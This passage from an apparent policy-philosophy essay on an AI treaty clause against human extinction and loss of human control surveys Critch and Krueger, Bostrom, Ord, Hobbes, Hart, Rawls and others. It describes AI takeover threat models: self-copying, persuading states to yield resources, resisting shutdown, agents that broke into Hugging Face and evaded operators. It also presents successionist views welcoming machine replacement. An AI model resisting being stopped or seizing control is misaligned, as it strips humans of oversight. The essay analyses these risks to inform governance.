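Critch went further in a podcast interview, which *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes at length. He uses "existential safety" for preserving human existence, and would keep "existential risk" for extinction alone. Bostrom, who popularised "existential risk", also applies it to some futures in which people survive. Critch calls those "societal-scale risks", and he did not want the people working on them to split over whether a particular outcome would be worse than extinction. He also pointed out that if many AI systems serve many people, and some people get rich while others get poor, it is debatable whether the AI is aligned with humanity. People can ask whether AI caused human extinction without having that debate. This is the best argument for the human-extinction rung, because rival states could put off the same debate.

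Even extinction has some unclear cases. If everyone replaced themselves with a digital copy of their own mind, people could reasonably disagree about whether humanity had died out. Critch and Krueger set aside extinction that people could have prevented at every stage but somehow did not. They also left open what it means for a system to "bring about" extinction. If one AI system builds another that makes the Earth uninhabitable, it is unclear whether the first system brought about the extinction. Negotiators can probably ignore digital copies for now, but a developer accused of breaking a treaty would raise the question of causation.

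### When a future for intelligent life conflicts with a human one

The philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, contrasts surviving with making good futures better. He uses "surviving" to mean avoiding futures of roughly zero value, not just staying alive. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* also counts it as a failure to survive if a superintelligence takes power from people without killing them and its future contains nothing of value.

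MacAskill also distinguishes between ensuring that Earth-originating intelligent life has any future at all, making human-controlled futures more likely, and making futures better, whether humans or AI systems control them. A survival minimum leaves out the last aim because the parties disagree most about it. Most AI safety work serves the second aim. It does little for the first, because an AI system that overthrew humanity would itself be Earth-originating intelligent life.

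Preserving intelligent life can conflict with keeping humans alive and in control when AI systems are able to outlive humans. Suppose engineers could build AI systems that run their own power stations and factories without people. If a pandemic then killed everyone, intelligent life would continue, but the same independence would make the systems much harder to stop. With invented figures, say that a pandemic has a 2% chance of killing everyone this century, and that independent AI systems would have a 5% chance of displacing humanity. Building them would cut the chance that intelligent life ends from 2% to almost nothing, but raise the chance that humans die out or lose control from 2% to about 7%.

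A party that cares only about intelligent life should build those systems, whereas a party that cares about humans should refuse. Agreeing only to protect intelligent life would therefore not be a first step towards protecting people, because it could lead to the opposite policy.

### The case for adding human control

People could survive without being in control, as giant pandas do in Forethought's comparison. One argument for forbidding loss of control as well is that most people don't want to survive this way. Another, which Critch and Krueger make in detail, is that such survival might not last. They call an AI system *prepotent* if its deployment would change the world at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even by unanimous agreement. A system might do this by outdoing all the world's scientists and engineers, by copying itself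 too fast for anyone to respond, or by persuading nations to hand over their resources. It need not be generally more intelligent than people, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by getting past its immune system.

Their argument then relies on how fragile people are. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and temperature and radiation within a narrow range, whereas machines already operate in space and on Mars. An AI system that keeps changing the Earth could push any of these conditions beyond what people can survive. Each way of doing so is unlikely, but there are many, so the chance that at least one happens is much higher. Critch and Krueger conclude that an arbitrarily chosen prepotent AI would most likely be as deadly to humans as an arbitrarily chosen planet.

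The weak point in this argument is that developers would not choose arbitrarily. They want to live too, so they would presumably try to build a system that left the atmosphere alone. Critch and Krueger accept that people might survive if they took enough care, but say that how much care is enough is beyond the scope of their work. Someone who trusts developers to take that care can consistently support a ban on causing human extinction without supporting a ban on losing control of AI.

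I find the argument from timing more convincing, and it does not depend on how likely extinction is after a takeover. By Critch and Krueger's definitions, people can no longer prevent their own extinction once an unsurvivable system is operating. Loss of control comes earlier or at the same time, and if it comes earlier, people may still be able to influence what happens next. Inspectors looking for systems that "could" cause extinction would need warning signs, and the ability to resist being stopped is probably the most useful one.

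Adding control loses the support of people who would like to hand power to wiser AI systems deliberately, even on terms that kept everyone alive. Critch and Krueger suggest that a sufficiently serious research effort might one day make such a handover possible. Adding control also makes a breach harder to establish. Greaves notes that shortly after a totalitarian takeover that seemed permanent, nobody could know for certain that it was, and the same would be true of a takeover by AI. A rule that required certainty about permanence would never apply. Official definitions differ on how severe and how lasting a loss of control must be, so drafters cannot simply borrow one.

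### Which humans would be in control

A bigger objection is that "human control" leaves open which humans are in control. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) warned that a small group in control of the first superintelligence might form a world government that reflected only its own peculiar values. The group's system would count as under control by Critch and Krueger's test, because its owners could still switch it off. A government that expects its rival to own the system may see little difference between that outcome and a system nobody controls.

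Negotiators could require democratic control, or control shared between nations. But then the minimum would contain a theory of legitimate government, and many states would refuse to sign it. If it requires only that some people be able to stop the system, it avoids such a theory but gives weaker states no protection from stronger ones.

People can also use survival as an excuse for taking control. Forethought imagines that small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable. Relative to a future with no such risk, the expected value is 99% without the government and 95% with it. A party that cared only about survival would still choose the government, even though its expected value is lower.

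I think the minimum should include control, but only in the sense that some people can still stop the system. The text should also say that it leaves open who those people are, and that it gives no state the right to take power over others to keep everyone safe. Weaker governments will want more, and they may have to get it through a separate bargain, as West Germany did when it signed the test ban.

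### Catastrophes that people could recover from

A ban on extinction and loss of control still permits almost unlimited suffering. Bostrom separated terminal risks from *endurable* ones, which humanity could eventually recover from, such as a conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style Reich. He made clear that endurable does not mean acceptable, but *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises him for setting the bar unnecessarily high and putting planetary-scale disasters in a lesser category.

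Most people probably agree with the critics. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also destroy all of future history. But he acknowledged that most people believe the opposite. A treaty that forbids only the death of everyone therefore reflects his view rather than theirs, and its drafters would struggle to explain why killing 99% of humanity does not break it.

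On the other hand, a ban on global catastrophe would be much harder to negotiate. It is easier to count deaths than to prove that a harm is permanent, but the parties would have to choose a number, and any number would look arbitrary. They would also have to decide how much of a war or a pandemic to blame on AI. Nuclear powers already have arsenals that could cause such a catastrophe, and they would resist any wording that covered their own war plans. There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding harms to the ban. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the lines around catastrophic risk are arbitrary and that research on AI safety should cover every kind of harm from AI, including bias and invasions of privacy. That may be a good principle for a research field, but few governments would agree to treat all of those harms as red lines.

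### The permanent loss of potential

Bostrom originally defined an existential risk as one that might "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he specified that the extinction must be premature and the potential must be for "desirable future development". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* sets these definitions beside the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter 2020 definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) applies the term to a world without humans, a world where civilization collapses and never recovers, and a world locked into a terrible form of civilization.

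These definitions cover far more than survival. Ten billion people could live in peace, with enough food and good medicine, and decide that they have all the technology they need. They never settle other planets or build advanced AI, and their descendants live contentedly in much the same way for hundreds of millions of years. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, this is an existential catastrophe. He calls it *permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never gets close to the highest level of technology it could feasibly reach. He regards that as an enormous loss on the face of it, because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, though he adds that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. Even so, a diplomat who promises to prevent existential catastrophes in his sense has promised to prevent this world.

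Many religious conservatives and environmentalists would find that world attractive and would withdraw their agreement at this point. So would anyone who doesn't want a treaty to judge which futures are desirable. Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that abstract definitions like this often hide moral assumptions.

A breach would also be almost impossible to identify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Most people would want to call that an existential catastrophe, but if humanity did escape, the loss would not have been permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. This definition covers the example, but it uses "value" to mean whatever we care about,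 which the parties to a survival minimum cannot agree on.

### What this means for the sample clause

The clause "No state will permit an AI system that could cause human extinction or escape human control" covers control as well as survival, and that seems to me the right scope. Because it refers to human extinction, an AI civilisation that outlived everyone would not satisfy it. Deleting the phrase about control might attract a few governments or companies that hope to hand power to AI one day, but it would remove the part of the clause most likely to apply before a disaster.

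The clause goes further than the survival minimum, though, because it does not require the escape to be permanent. A system that evaded its operators for an afternoon would breach it. Drafters could adopt Critch and Krueger's test and count a system as having escaped only if no group of people acting together could stop it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would presumably not meet that test, so incidents like theirs would need separate, more detailed rules.

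Mass death also belongs in a separate agreement, where the parties can argue about numbers without putting the ban on extinction at risk. The clause should not replace its two dangers with the phrase "existential catastrophe". Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and one of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A signatory that wanted to leave could then argue that a lasting ban on advanced AI was itself the catastrophe it had promised to prevent.

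## Finding a reason for each value system to accept it

A minimal agreement to prevent human extinction and the permanent loss of human control needs support from people with very different values, each of whom needs a reason to accept it on their own terms. Proponents usually offer everyone the same argument, that survival is useful whatever else a person values. This is a strong argument for survival but a weaker one for human control, because someone always holds that control, and a government may fear its rival's control as much as it values its own.

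### Hobbes, Hart and Rawls on what everyone needs

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), built his theory of politics on the wish to stay alive. He defined a law of nature as a rule, discovered by reason, that forbids people to do anything that would destroy their own lives. He concluded that people should seek peace wherever there is hope of it, and should give up their freedom to do as they like if others give up theirs. Someone who disarmed alone would make himself prey, so in Hobbes's theory the wish to survive gives people a good reason to make an agreement and keep it as long as others keep it too.

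Hobbes knew in 1651 that some people rejected survival as a starting point. In a later chapter of *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, he mentioned those who thought natural law served eternal happiness after death and not the preservation of life on earth. He answered that nobody has natural knowledge of what happens after death, which would hardly satisfy a believer who relies on revelation.

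The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a similar approach three centuries later in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Laws and Morals*, he discussed the old idea that human beings have a proper purpose, which for Aristotle included cultivating the intellect and for Aquinas knowing God. People have always disputed such purposes. Hart kept only the most basic one, survival, and treated the wish to survive as a fact about most people that could have been otherwise. He thought that anyone discussing how people should live together has to assume that they want to live, because the discussion is not about the rules of "a suicide club".

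Hart then added some obvious facts. People are vulnerable to attack, roughly equal in strength, only moderately altruistic, short of resources, and prone to put their immediate interests first. To last, a society of such people must restrict violence, protect some form of property, uphold promises, and punish those who exploit everyone else's restraint. Hart called these rules the "minimum content of natural law". Accepting them doesn't require a theory of the good life, so they are the closest thing in legal philosophy to a survival minimum.

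Hart acknowledged that this established little. A society can survive while protecting only some of its members, as slave-owning societies did, and he gave Nazi Germany and South Africa as more recent examples. His rules also depend on people being roughly equal. Even the strongest man has to sleep, so he gains from making peace with weaker ones, but someone immensely stronger who needed little rest might gain almost nothing from it. Hart thought international law already had this problem. States differed so much in strength that they had never managed to organise sanctions, and they had kept the law from governing their vital interests.

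Rawls's version of the idea is the *primary good*. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own religion, wealth, talents or ambitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they would still want things that help with almost any plan of life. Rawls listed rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Survival is not on the list because he was listing what social institutions distribute, and he took it for granted that people would be alive to receive it.

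An all-purpose good is something you would have reason to want before you knew what else you wanted. Survival fits that description about as well as anything could. A nun, a footballer and a revolutionary all need to be alive to do what they care about. Even if the nun is not afraid of death, she has prayers to say and sick people to look after. The people Rawls imagines do not envy one another, so they care how much they have and not whether others have more. Governments usually do care whether others have more wealth or weapons, but survival is easier to agree on because one country's survival does not use up another's.

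This argument has a gap, though. Hobbes and Hart wrote about the survival of individuals and societies, not of the human species. A man of eighty could follow all of Hobbes's rules without caring whether anyone will be alive in 2150. If an AI catastrophe is likely within a few decades, the gap hardly matters, because the catastrophe would kill most people now living, and they can oppose it out of self-interest. If it is more distant, they need some reason to care about people who do not exist yet, and moral theories disagree about that.

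### The argument that every moral theory agrees

In *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's Practical Ethics blog, the philosopher Theron Pummer argued that every minimally plausible moral view gives people strong reasons to reduce the risk of extinction. He started with consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their results are. If future people matter as much as present ones and would have good lives, their number makes preventing extinction more important than anything else. Pummer thought this was arguably true even if each future person counted for only 0.001% as much as someone alive today.

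Deontologists judge actions by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists judge them by the character people show in acting. Pummer pointed out that both groups think results matter too. He quoted Rawls, who was not a consequentialist but called any ethical doctrine that ignored consequences "irrational, crazy". So deontologists and virtue ethicists should also want to prevent extinction, at least when they can do it without seriously harming others or damaging their own character.

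Pummer even tried to persuade egoists, who care only about their own good. An egoist interested only in pleasure is hard to persuade, though he might want the world to last if he planned to have his body frozen and revived. Most egoists think a good life involves more than pleasure, and for them Pummer relied on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that much of what makes our lives worthwhile depends on other people living after us. A cancer researcher, for example, would probably lose heart if she learned that everybody would die a year after her own death.

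His last argument is for people who remain unconvinced but admit they might be wrong. If someone is 99% sure that future people do not matter, and a trillion of them could exist, giving the other view its 1% weight still leaves the equivalent of ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive now. This is the least persuasive part of the case, because it relies on multiplying small probabilities by huge numbers to make decisions, and many of those he wants to persuade reject that method.

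Pummer defended a narrower claim than his title suggests. In replies to readers, he said he meant only that reducing the risk is very important, and had left open how important it is compared with other things people could do. He also said his concern was sentient and especially intelligent life, not humanity as such. He had in mind a catastrophe that would quickly wipe out all sentient life on Earth, as a huge asteroid or a sufficiently extreme nuclear war might. A takeover by conscious AI systems that outlived us would not be such a catastrophe. His argument therefore supports the weakest standard, a ban on the extinction of intelligent life, much better than it supports the survival minimum.

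Beckstead, Singer and Wage (2013), in *Preventing human extinction*, made a related case that relies heavily on future people. They accepted that billions of painful deaths would be terrible, but thought the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations. Their example was the eruption of the Toba volcano about 70,000 years ago, which many scientists believe nearly killed off our ancestors. If it had killed them all, about 100 billion people would never have lived, and the suffering of those who died would seem trivial next to that loss.

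Some people think that nobody can benefit from being brought into existence, so the absence of future people harms no one. Beckstead and colleagues replied with the case of a woman who knows that any child she conceives in the next few months will be in constant pain and die young. Conceiving the child would clearly be bad for it. If existence can never benefit a child, then having children always risks harming them with no possible benefit to them in return, and so would seem to be wrong. They thought most people would reject that conclusion. A critic can still hold, as many people do, that parents have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones.

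In the abstract of *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead wrote that the importance of preventing extinction, compared with other good uses of money, is "highly sensitive" to whether it matters that people exist in the future. The joint article left open how much anyone should spend on preventing extinction. Singer had argued that extinction would be an almost unimaginable loss, but he later said publicly that the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, was putting "too much resources" into speculative long-term causes, according to Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety 'Rather Speculative Long-Termism'?* (2019). He was happy for people to donate to AI safety but did not think it deserved large-scale investment.

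In *The Precipice*, Ord gives several reasons to prevent extinction, some of which don't depend on counting future people. Extinction would kill everyone alive today. It would also betray earlier generations, who built up knowledge and institutions and passed them on expecting us to do the same. Ord adds that risking extinction shows that humanity lacks prudence and patience, like a reckless teenager. And if there is no intelligent life elsewhere, our extinction would leave nobody in the universe who could understand it or try to make it better.

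This variety of reasons is more useful for building broad agreement than one decisive argument. A conservative who distrusts calculations about trillions of lives may still want humanity to survive because he feels a debt to his ancestors. But different reasons for protecting humanity can justify very different sacrifices. Someone moved only by the deaths of people alive today has no special reason to prioritize preventing a small chance of extinction over preventing a much larger chance of a war that kills millions.

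### Leech's list of people who can ignore the argument

In *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), posted under the name technicalities, the researcher Gavin Leech went through the exceptions systematically. He began with an imaginary person who thinks that only art makes life worth living. Extinction would destroy all art and make new art impossible, so this person should want to prevent it. The same reasoning works for almost any other value, so communists and property owners should both want to prevent extinction. Leech took a list of more than a hundred values from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, including adventure, obedience, communism, property and monogamy.

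Leech thought this conclusion was rather obvious by itself. It becomes interesting only if preventing extinction is the most important thing a person can do for art, or for communism, which requires extinction to be preventable and fairly likely to happen fairly soon. He was 70% confident in the overall argument, but warned that this kind of convergence is often suspicious when people are trying to persuade themselves or others.

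Leech's exceptions include egoists, people who think nothing can be done, and people whose duties to those close to them outweigh any number of strangers. He also exempts nihilists, who think nothing is right or wrong, and antinatalists, who think it is wrong to bring people into existence. He noticed that an environmentalist who wanted humans gone would still have to oppose most of the ways it could happen, since a disaster that killed every human would probably kill many other species as well.

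A reader of Leech's post pointed out that the argument also works in reverse. Extinction would end all cruelty and injustice too, so anyone who cares mainly about preventing them could use the same reasoning to welcome it. Leech replied that few people care mainly about eliminating something bad. Nearly everybody values both promoting good things and preventing bad ones, and most think life is worth having overall. That is probably enough for a treaty, but the argument still depends on a judgement about the balance of good and bad in human life, so survival is not an entirely neutral basis for agreement.

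Leech also considered people who care only about those who will live whatever we do. He thought a chance of extinction of perhaps 1% over the next 80 years would probably oblige them to act, because they and their families would be among the dead. Other readers compared the cost per life saved. One cited an estimate of $100,000 for reducing existential risk, against about $3,500 for a malaria charity, and another cited an estimate of $3 to $1,000 for reducing AI risk. Both wanted to save as many present lives as they could, but their estimates for reducing risk differed by a factor of at least 100.

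Another reader, who liked the post, suggested that the most common objection outside the effective altruism movement is that people may trust someone else to deal with extinction and prefer to look after their own families and communities. Similarly, the government of a medium-sized country may sincerely want humanity to survive but leave the matter to the United States and China.

### Honouring a value and promoting it

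The most interesting group on Leech's list is Kantians, Aristotelians and some religious believers. He used the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between *honouring* a value, which means living up to it in your own conduct, and *promoting* it, which means bringing about as much of it as possible. A pacifist who honours peace refuses to fight, while someone who promotes peace might fight one war to prevent three.

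A person who honours human life refuses to kill. She may think that extinction would be the saddest thing that could happen and still have no duty to prevent it, because she did not cause it and has broken none of her own obligations. She could consistently spend her life caring for her parents and teaching mathematics. Leech thought that much of non-consequentialist ethics therefore does not require people to prevent extinction, unless doing so is itself a duty or part of another one, such as generosity.

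Pummer disagreed because he thought any plausible ethics of this kind must include some duty to promote good results. Leech replied that such an ethics would be utilitarianism in disguise. Pummer's view seems stronger. Kant himself thought people had a duty to help others, but he left them much freedom to decide when and how much to help, which no utilitarian would do. A Kantian can therefore have some reason to work against extinction without having to put it ahead of everything else.

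But the distinction matters less for a treaty than Leech's discussion suggests, and it may even help. Leech was asking whether people should devote their careers and donations to preventing extinction, whereas a red line mostly prohibits governments from doing something. Hart observed that the basic requirements shared by law and morality are mostly prohibitions too, and that the most important are rules against violence. People who honour human life have no difficulty accepting a rule against building a machine that could kill everyone. The sample clause becomes harder for them to accept only when "permit" obliges a state to stop private companies or other countries.

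People who promote survival may be less reliable signatories than people who honour it. Suppose a government believes that its rival will soon build a dangerous system whatever anyone promises, and that its own engineers are more careful. If it wants only to minimise the chance of extinction, it has a reason to break the agreement and build the system first. A government that honours the rule would refuse, just as a pacifist refuses to fight a war that might prevent others. The first government may be right about the risk, but its rival can reason the same way, and then both would race to build the system even though each wants to prevent extinction.

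### Seven positions and their reasons

The table applies these distinctions to seven positions negotiators might meet. It simplifies all of them, and many people hold more than one. "What they would give up" means the sacrifices people who hold a position would accept to prevent extinction, and the limits on those sacrifices.

| Position | Reason to prevent extinction | Strength of the reason | What they would give up | Support for human control |
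|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | It would end all future well-being | Very strong if future people count and would have good lives | Almost anything, if the expected benefit is larger | Only as a means to well-being |
| Kantian | Causing it would treat everyone alive as expendable | Very strong against causing it, looser about stopping others | Their own advantage, but not other people's rights | Yes, because nobody should be subject to another's arbitrary will |
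| Contractualist | Everyone could reasonably reject rules that let others gamble with their lives | Strong for living people, disputed for possible future people | What it is fair to ask of each person | Yes, on terms that the people affected could accept |
| Religious stewardship | God entrusted the Earth and human life to people | Strong, but tempered by trust in God | Wealth and technology, but not worship | Yes, because people must answer for what they were given |
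| Confucian | It would end the family line that joins ancestors and descendants | Strong, beginning with one's own family and country | Personal gain and some individual freedom | Yes, under wise rulers, whom voters need not have chosen |
| Nationalist | No nation can outlive humanity | Strong, unless defeat by a rival seems more likely | Little that would weaken the nation against its rivals | Yes for their own country's control, no for a rival's |
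| Liberal democratic | Everyone has a right to life, and only living people can be free | Strong, but liberty also counts | Some commercial freedom, but not elections or basic rights | Yes, if the people in control answer to voters |

All seven value systems have a reason to oppose extinction and would reject a policy of deliberately causing it. They differ much more over what they would sacrifice to prevent it. A utilitarian might accept a harsh world government if it made humanity safer, whereas a liberal democrat would probably accept some extra risk to avoid one. A committed nationalist might accept even more risk. During the Cold War, some Americans used the slogan "better dead than red" to express a view about their country, though it would sound absurd as a view about humanity.

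The religious case is complicated. The writer Dominic Roser, who had considered how much Christians should worry about the distant future, replied to Leech's post. A believer who thinks that God acts in the world may reasonably worry less about extinction than an atheist would, although Roser thought the far future deserved more attention than it usually gets. He also noted that humanity could claim to have already carried out the command in Genesis to fill the earth. Leech replied that God might work through ordinary causes, including human efforts to prevent disasters. A believer who agreed would have as much reason to act as anyone else.

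For a Confucian, the obvious reason to value human survival is the family. Mencius, the most influential of Confucius's followers, counted having no descendants as the worst failure of duty towards one's parents, and extinction would leave everyone without descendants. The tradition is less clear about human control, because Confucians value human relationships but have often cared more about whether rulers govern well than about how they were chosen. A Confucian could perhaps imagine a very wise AI adviser, but an AI ruler would be harder to accept, since a machine would have no parents to honour and could not set an example of a well-lived human life.

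Utilitarians are the least committed to human control. If an AI system would make people's lives much better than their own governments could, a utilitarian would not object in principle to handing it power. Successionists would go further. A utilitarian can still support the survival minimum, because no one can yet tell whether a particular system would be benevolent and a mistake could be permanent. That reason is good for now but would weaken as testing improved, so a utilitarian's support for human control is temporary, unlike a Kantian's.

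### Whose control a state wants to keep

Human control does much worse than survival as an all-purpose good. The ability to stop a powerful AI system is useful to whoever has it, whatever their goals, but not necessarily to everyone else. A dissident in a dictatorship has little to gain from her government's control of a powerful surveillance system, and would probably be happier if it broke down. Like the goods on Rawls's list, control is useful for almost any purpose, but its value to rival states usually depends on how much control the others have. If one state gains control over the most capable systems, another loses security.

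Hobbes thought that when people fear one another, the most reasonable way to be safe is *anticipation*, which means overpowering everyone you can until no one is left who could threaten you. He regarded this as no more than self-preservation required. People who would be content with modest power have to seek more, because others may not be content. Hobbes thought kings lived permanently in this state, watching one another like gladiators, but he considered it tolerable because they protected their subjects' work. He was writing long before any weapon could kill everyone, and a race to build uncontrollable AI would take away that protection.

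A state can sincerely oppose losing control of AI and still prefer to race. Suppose a government gives 100 points to a future in which it controls the most powerful AI, 50 to one in which neither side dominates, and 0 to one in which its rival does. An agreement would secure the 50. The government thinks a race has a 60% chance of ending with its own dominance, a 30% chance of ending with its rival's, and a 10% chance of ending with a system nobody can control.

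If the government thinks that losing control would be no worse than living under its rival, the race is worth 60 points and the agreement only 50. If it gives losing control −200 points, the race is worth 40 and it should sign. The two choices are equal at −100. Everything else in the example stays the same, including the government's confidence that it is ahead, so the decision depends on whether its leaders consider uncontrolled AI a worse disaster than a rival's victory or another version of the same one.

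This is why the two sides of a rivalry can read the sample clause's phrase "human control" differently. An American official and a Chinese official may both take it as a promise that no machine will rule people, but each may still think of the other country's systems when asked what could go wrong. Both governments could sign the clause and use it to justify getting ahead, on the theory that only their own control is safe.

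Critch and Krueger's test for loss of control, which is whether any group of people could still stop an AI system, solves part of the problem. Every government has some power over events and would lose it to a system that no group of people could stop. Governments may agree on this more easily than philosophers, since a utilitarian can imagine welcoming a benevolent machine ruler, but presidents and party secretaries have little reason to. The test doesn't cover the fear that a rival will control AI, which would need separate guarantees, such as limits on particular military uses.

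### An overlapping consensus or a truce

People with these different values come close to an overlapping consensus against extinction. They have their own moral reasons to oppose it, and in most cases those reasons would still hold if the balance of power changed. A Kantian whose country had won the race would still think it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives, and a Confucian would still want descendants. Rawls called this stability "for the right reasons", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The nationalist's support is the least secure, because what helps a nation survive usually, but not always, helps humanity survive.

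On human control, the agreement looks much more like a modus vivendi. Rival states could sincerely agree, each for its own reasons, that nobody should build a system that no one can stop. But each would keep its promise largely because the other did. Hobbes thought that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word" and that people kept their word from fear of the consequences of breaking it.

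The moral reasons may still matter inside each country. A government may sign a treaty mainly because of the balance of power, but its voters, churches, scientists or party elders may support it because they think it is right. If the balance shifts, these supporters have no reason to change their minds, and they can make it harder for their leaders to withdraw. A government that silences its critics would find it easier to leave.

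## Answering views that reject human survival or human control

Most value systems give people some reason to oppose extinction, but a few people think that humanity ought to end or that AI systems ought to inherit the world. Others want people to live but would let AI systems govern them. Leech argued that preventing extinction serves almost every value, but he exempted antinatalists and nihilists. A negotiator can't exempt such people, because some people who build AI hold related views.

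### Where views of extinction part company

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres sorted these views by distinguishing the event of dying out, which has victims, from the condition of having died out, in which nobody remains. Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the *consensus view*, that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. People disagree about what else, if anything, would be bad about it.

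According to an *equivalence view*, human extinction would be bad only because of the harm to its victims. Killing all eight billion people would be the worst possible massacre, but only because it had the most victims. *Further-loss views* add the loss of everything that would have followed, such as future happiness, art and science. Parfit takes a view of this kind when he compares the two nuclear wars. *Pro-extinctionists* think that a world without people would be better than one with them, though most of them accept the consensus view too.

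The three views differ most clearly on a peaceful ending, in which everyone freely decides to have no children. An equivalence theorist would see nothing wrong with it, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", and a pro-extinctionist would welcome it. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone that birth is a harm, so the species dies out over 120 years. The sample clause forbids such a system because it "could cause human extinction", but an equivalence theorist would not object if the system's arguments were honest. If the system killed everyone instead, all three camps would condemn the killing.

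Most ordinary people seem to lean towards the equivalence view. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Respondents thought that humanity should prevent its extinction, but did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left a few survivors. More of them found it uniquely bad when asked to think about the long-term consequences. A treaty that appeals only to the consensus view therefore relies on something most people already believe, unlike one that appeals to trillions of future lives.

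### Antinatalists and negative utilitarians

The philosopher David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. For a person who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If the person never exists, Benatar argues, the absence of pain is still good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. He concludes that existence has a disadvantage that non-existence lacks.

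This asymmetry would explain the common judgement that parents have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. It would also explain why we feel sorry for people who suffer on a distant island but don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty one.

Critics object that, on this asymmetry, even a life of eighty blissful years and one pinprick would harm the person who lived it. Benatar accepts this implication. The judgement about children also has a simpler explanation, because a miserable child has a complaint against its parents and a child who never exists has none.

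Benatar could accept a ban on AI systems that might kill everyone, so a negotiator doesn't need to refute his argument for human extinction. He thinks it is permissible for humanity to go extinct by dying without descendants, but not by killing. He also thinks that a life not worth starting may well be worth continuing, and he would consider letting some people have children so that the last generations did not suffer too badly. He could not accept a preamble that celebrated humanity's long future.

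*Negative utilitarians* give priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness, and the strictest think nothing else matters. Their best argument is that extreme suffering seems too bad for anyone else's pleasure to outweigh. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised the classic objection in 1958, which is that on the strict view, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it.

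Some negative utilitarians have openly discussed human extinction. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread: Existential Choices Debate Week*, one participant wrote that there was "nothing bad about extinction itself". Another thought that the far future would probably be worse than nothing. Asked why he did not try to make extinction more likely, he replied that it would be hard to do so without breaking good rules such as those against lying and killing. A third worried that, without humans, wild animals might go on suffering for millions of years and aliens with worse values might settle space. These are practical reasons against causing extinction, and most of them would no longer apply if someone found a safe and certain way to do it.

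The philosopher Simon Knutsson has pointed out that ordinary utilitarians have a similar problem. If killing everyone would make room for happier beings, a theory that only adds up happiness implies that we should do it. So the objection to Smart's ruler applies to anyone who treats people as containers for well-being, and it also applies to replacing humanity with AI.

### Ecological and religious hopes for an end

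The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose best-known spokesman is the American activist Les Knight, asks people to stop having children for the sake of other species. Its motto is "May we live long and die out". Knight seems willing to regard as allies people who stay childless because of climate change, but the online magazine The Outline objected that most of them probably want the Earth to be more liveable for the children who are born.

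A more radical position rejects green reform as well. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* reviews the critic Adam Kirsch's account of "Anthropocene antihumanists", who notice that clean energy and sustainable farming often increase human power over nature. If human domination is the problem, better technology makes it worse, and some of them would welcome the collapse of civilisation. Somebody who values ecosystems for their own sake can't easily dismiss this argument, but it doesn't support releasing an uncontrolled AI, which might use a forest as raw material as readily as a city. Critch and Krueger's argument about changes to air, water and temperature also applies to most animals.

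Very few radical ecologists have called for killing everyone. A tiny group called the Gaia Liberation Front did, and proposed using engineered diseases. No treaty wording could win its agreement, and governments already treat such plans as a police matter.

Religious expectations of the end of the world are far more common, but they seldom include a wish for extinction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) points out that Christian millenarian movements expected Christ to transform society into a permanent utopia, whereas modern technological prophecies predict that machines will destroy it. A believer may still ask why anyone should promise to preserve a world that God intends to replace. The usual answer within these traditions is that God decides the timing. Jewish writers call trying to hurry it "forcing the end", and most condemn it. The obvious exception is Aum Shinrikyo,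 the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Some visions of AI have a similar structure. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a dream in which the world is broken, the body is doomed to die and technology frees the mind from the body. Thelot traces this dream to the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who explicitly expected machines to take over.

### Successionists

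Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early successionist. He described himself in 1989 as an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century", according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. He thought genes had brought about their own replacement by producing creatures who could build machines that no longer needed biology. He called the machines "the children of our minds" and thought we should be glad to see them take over.

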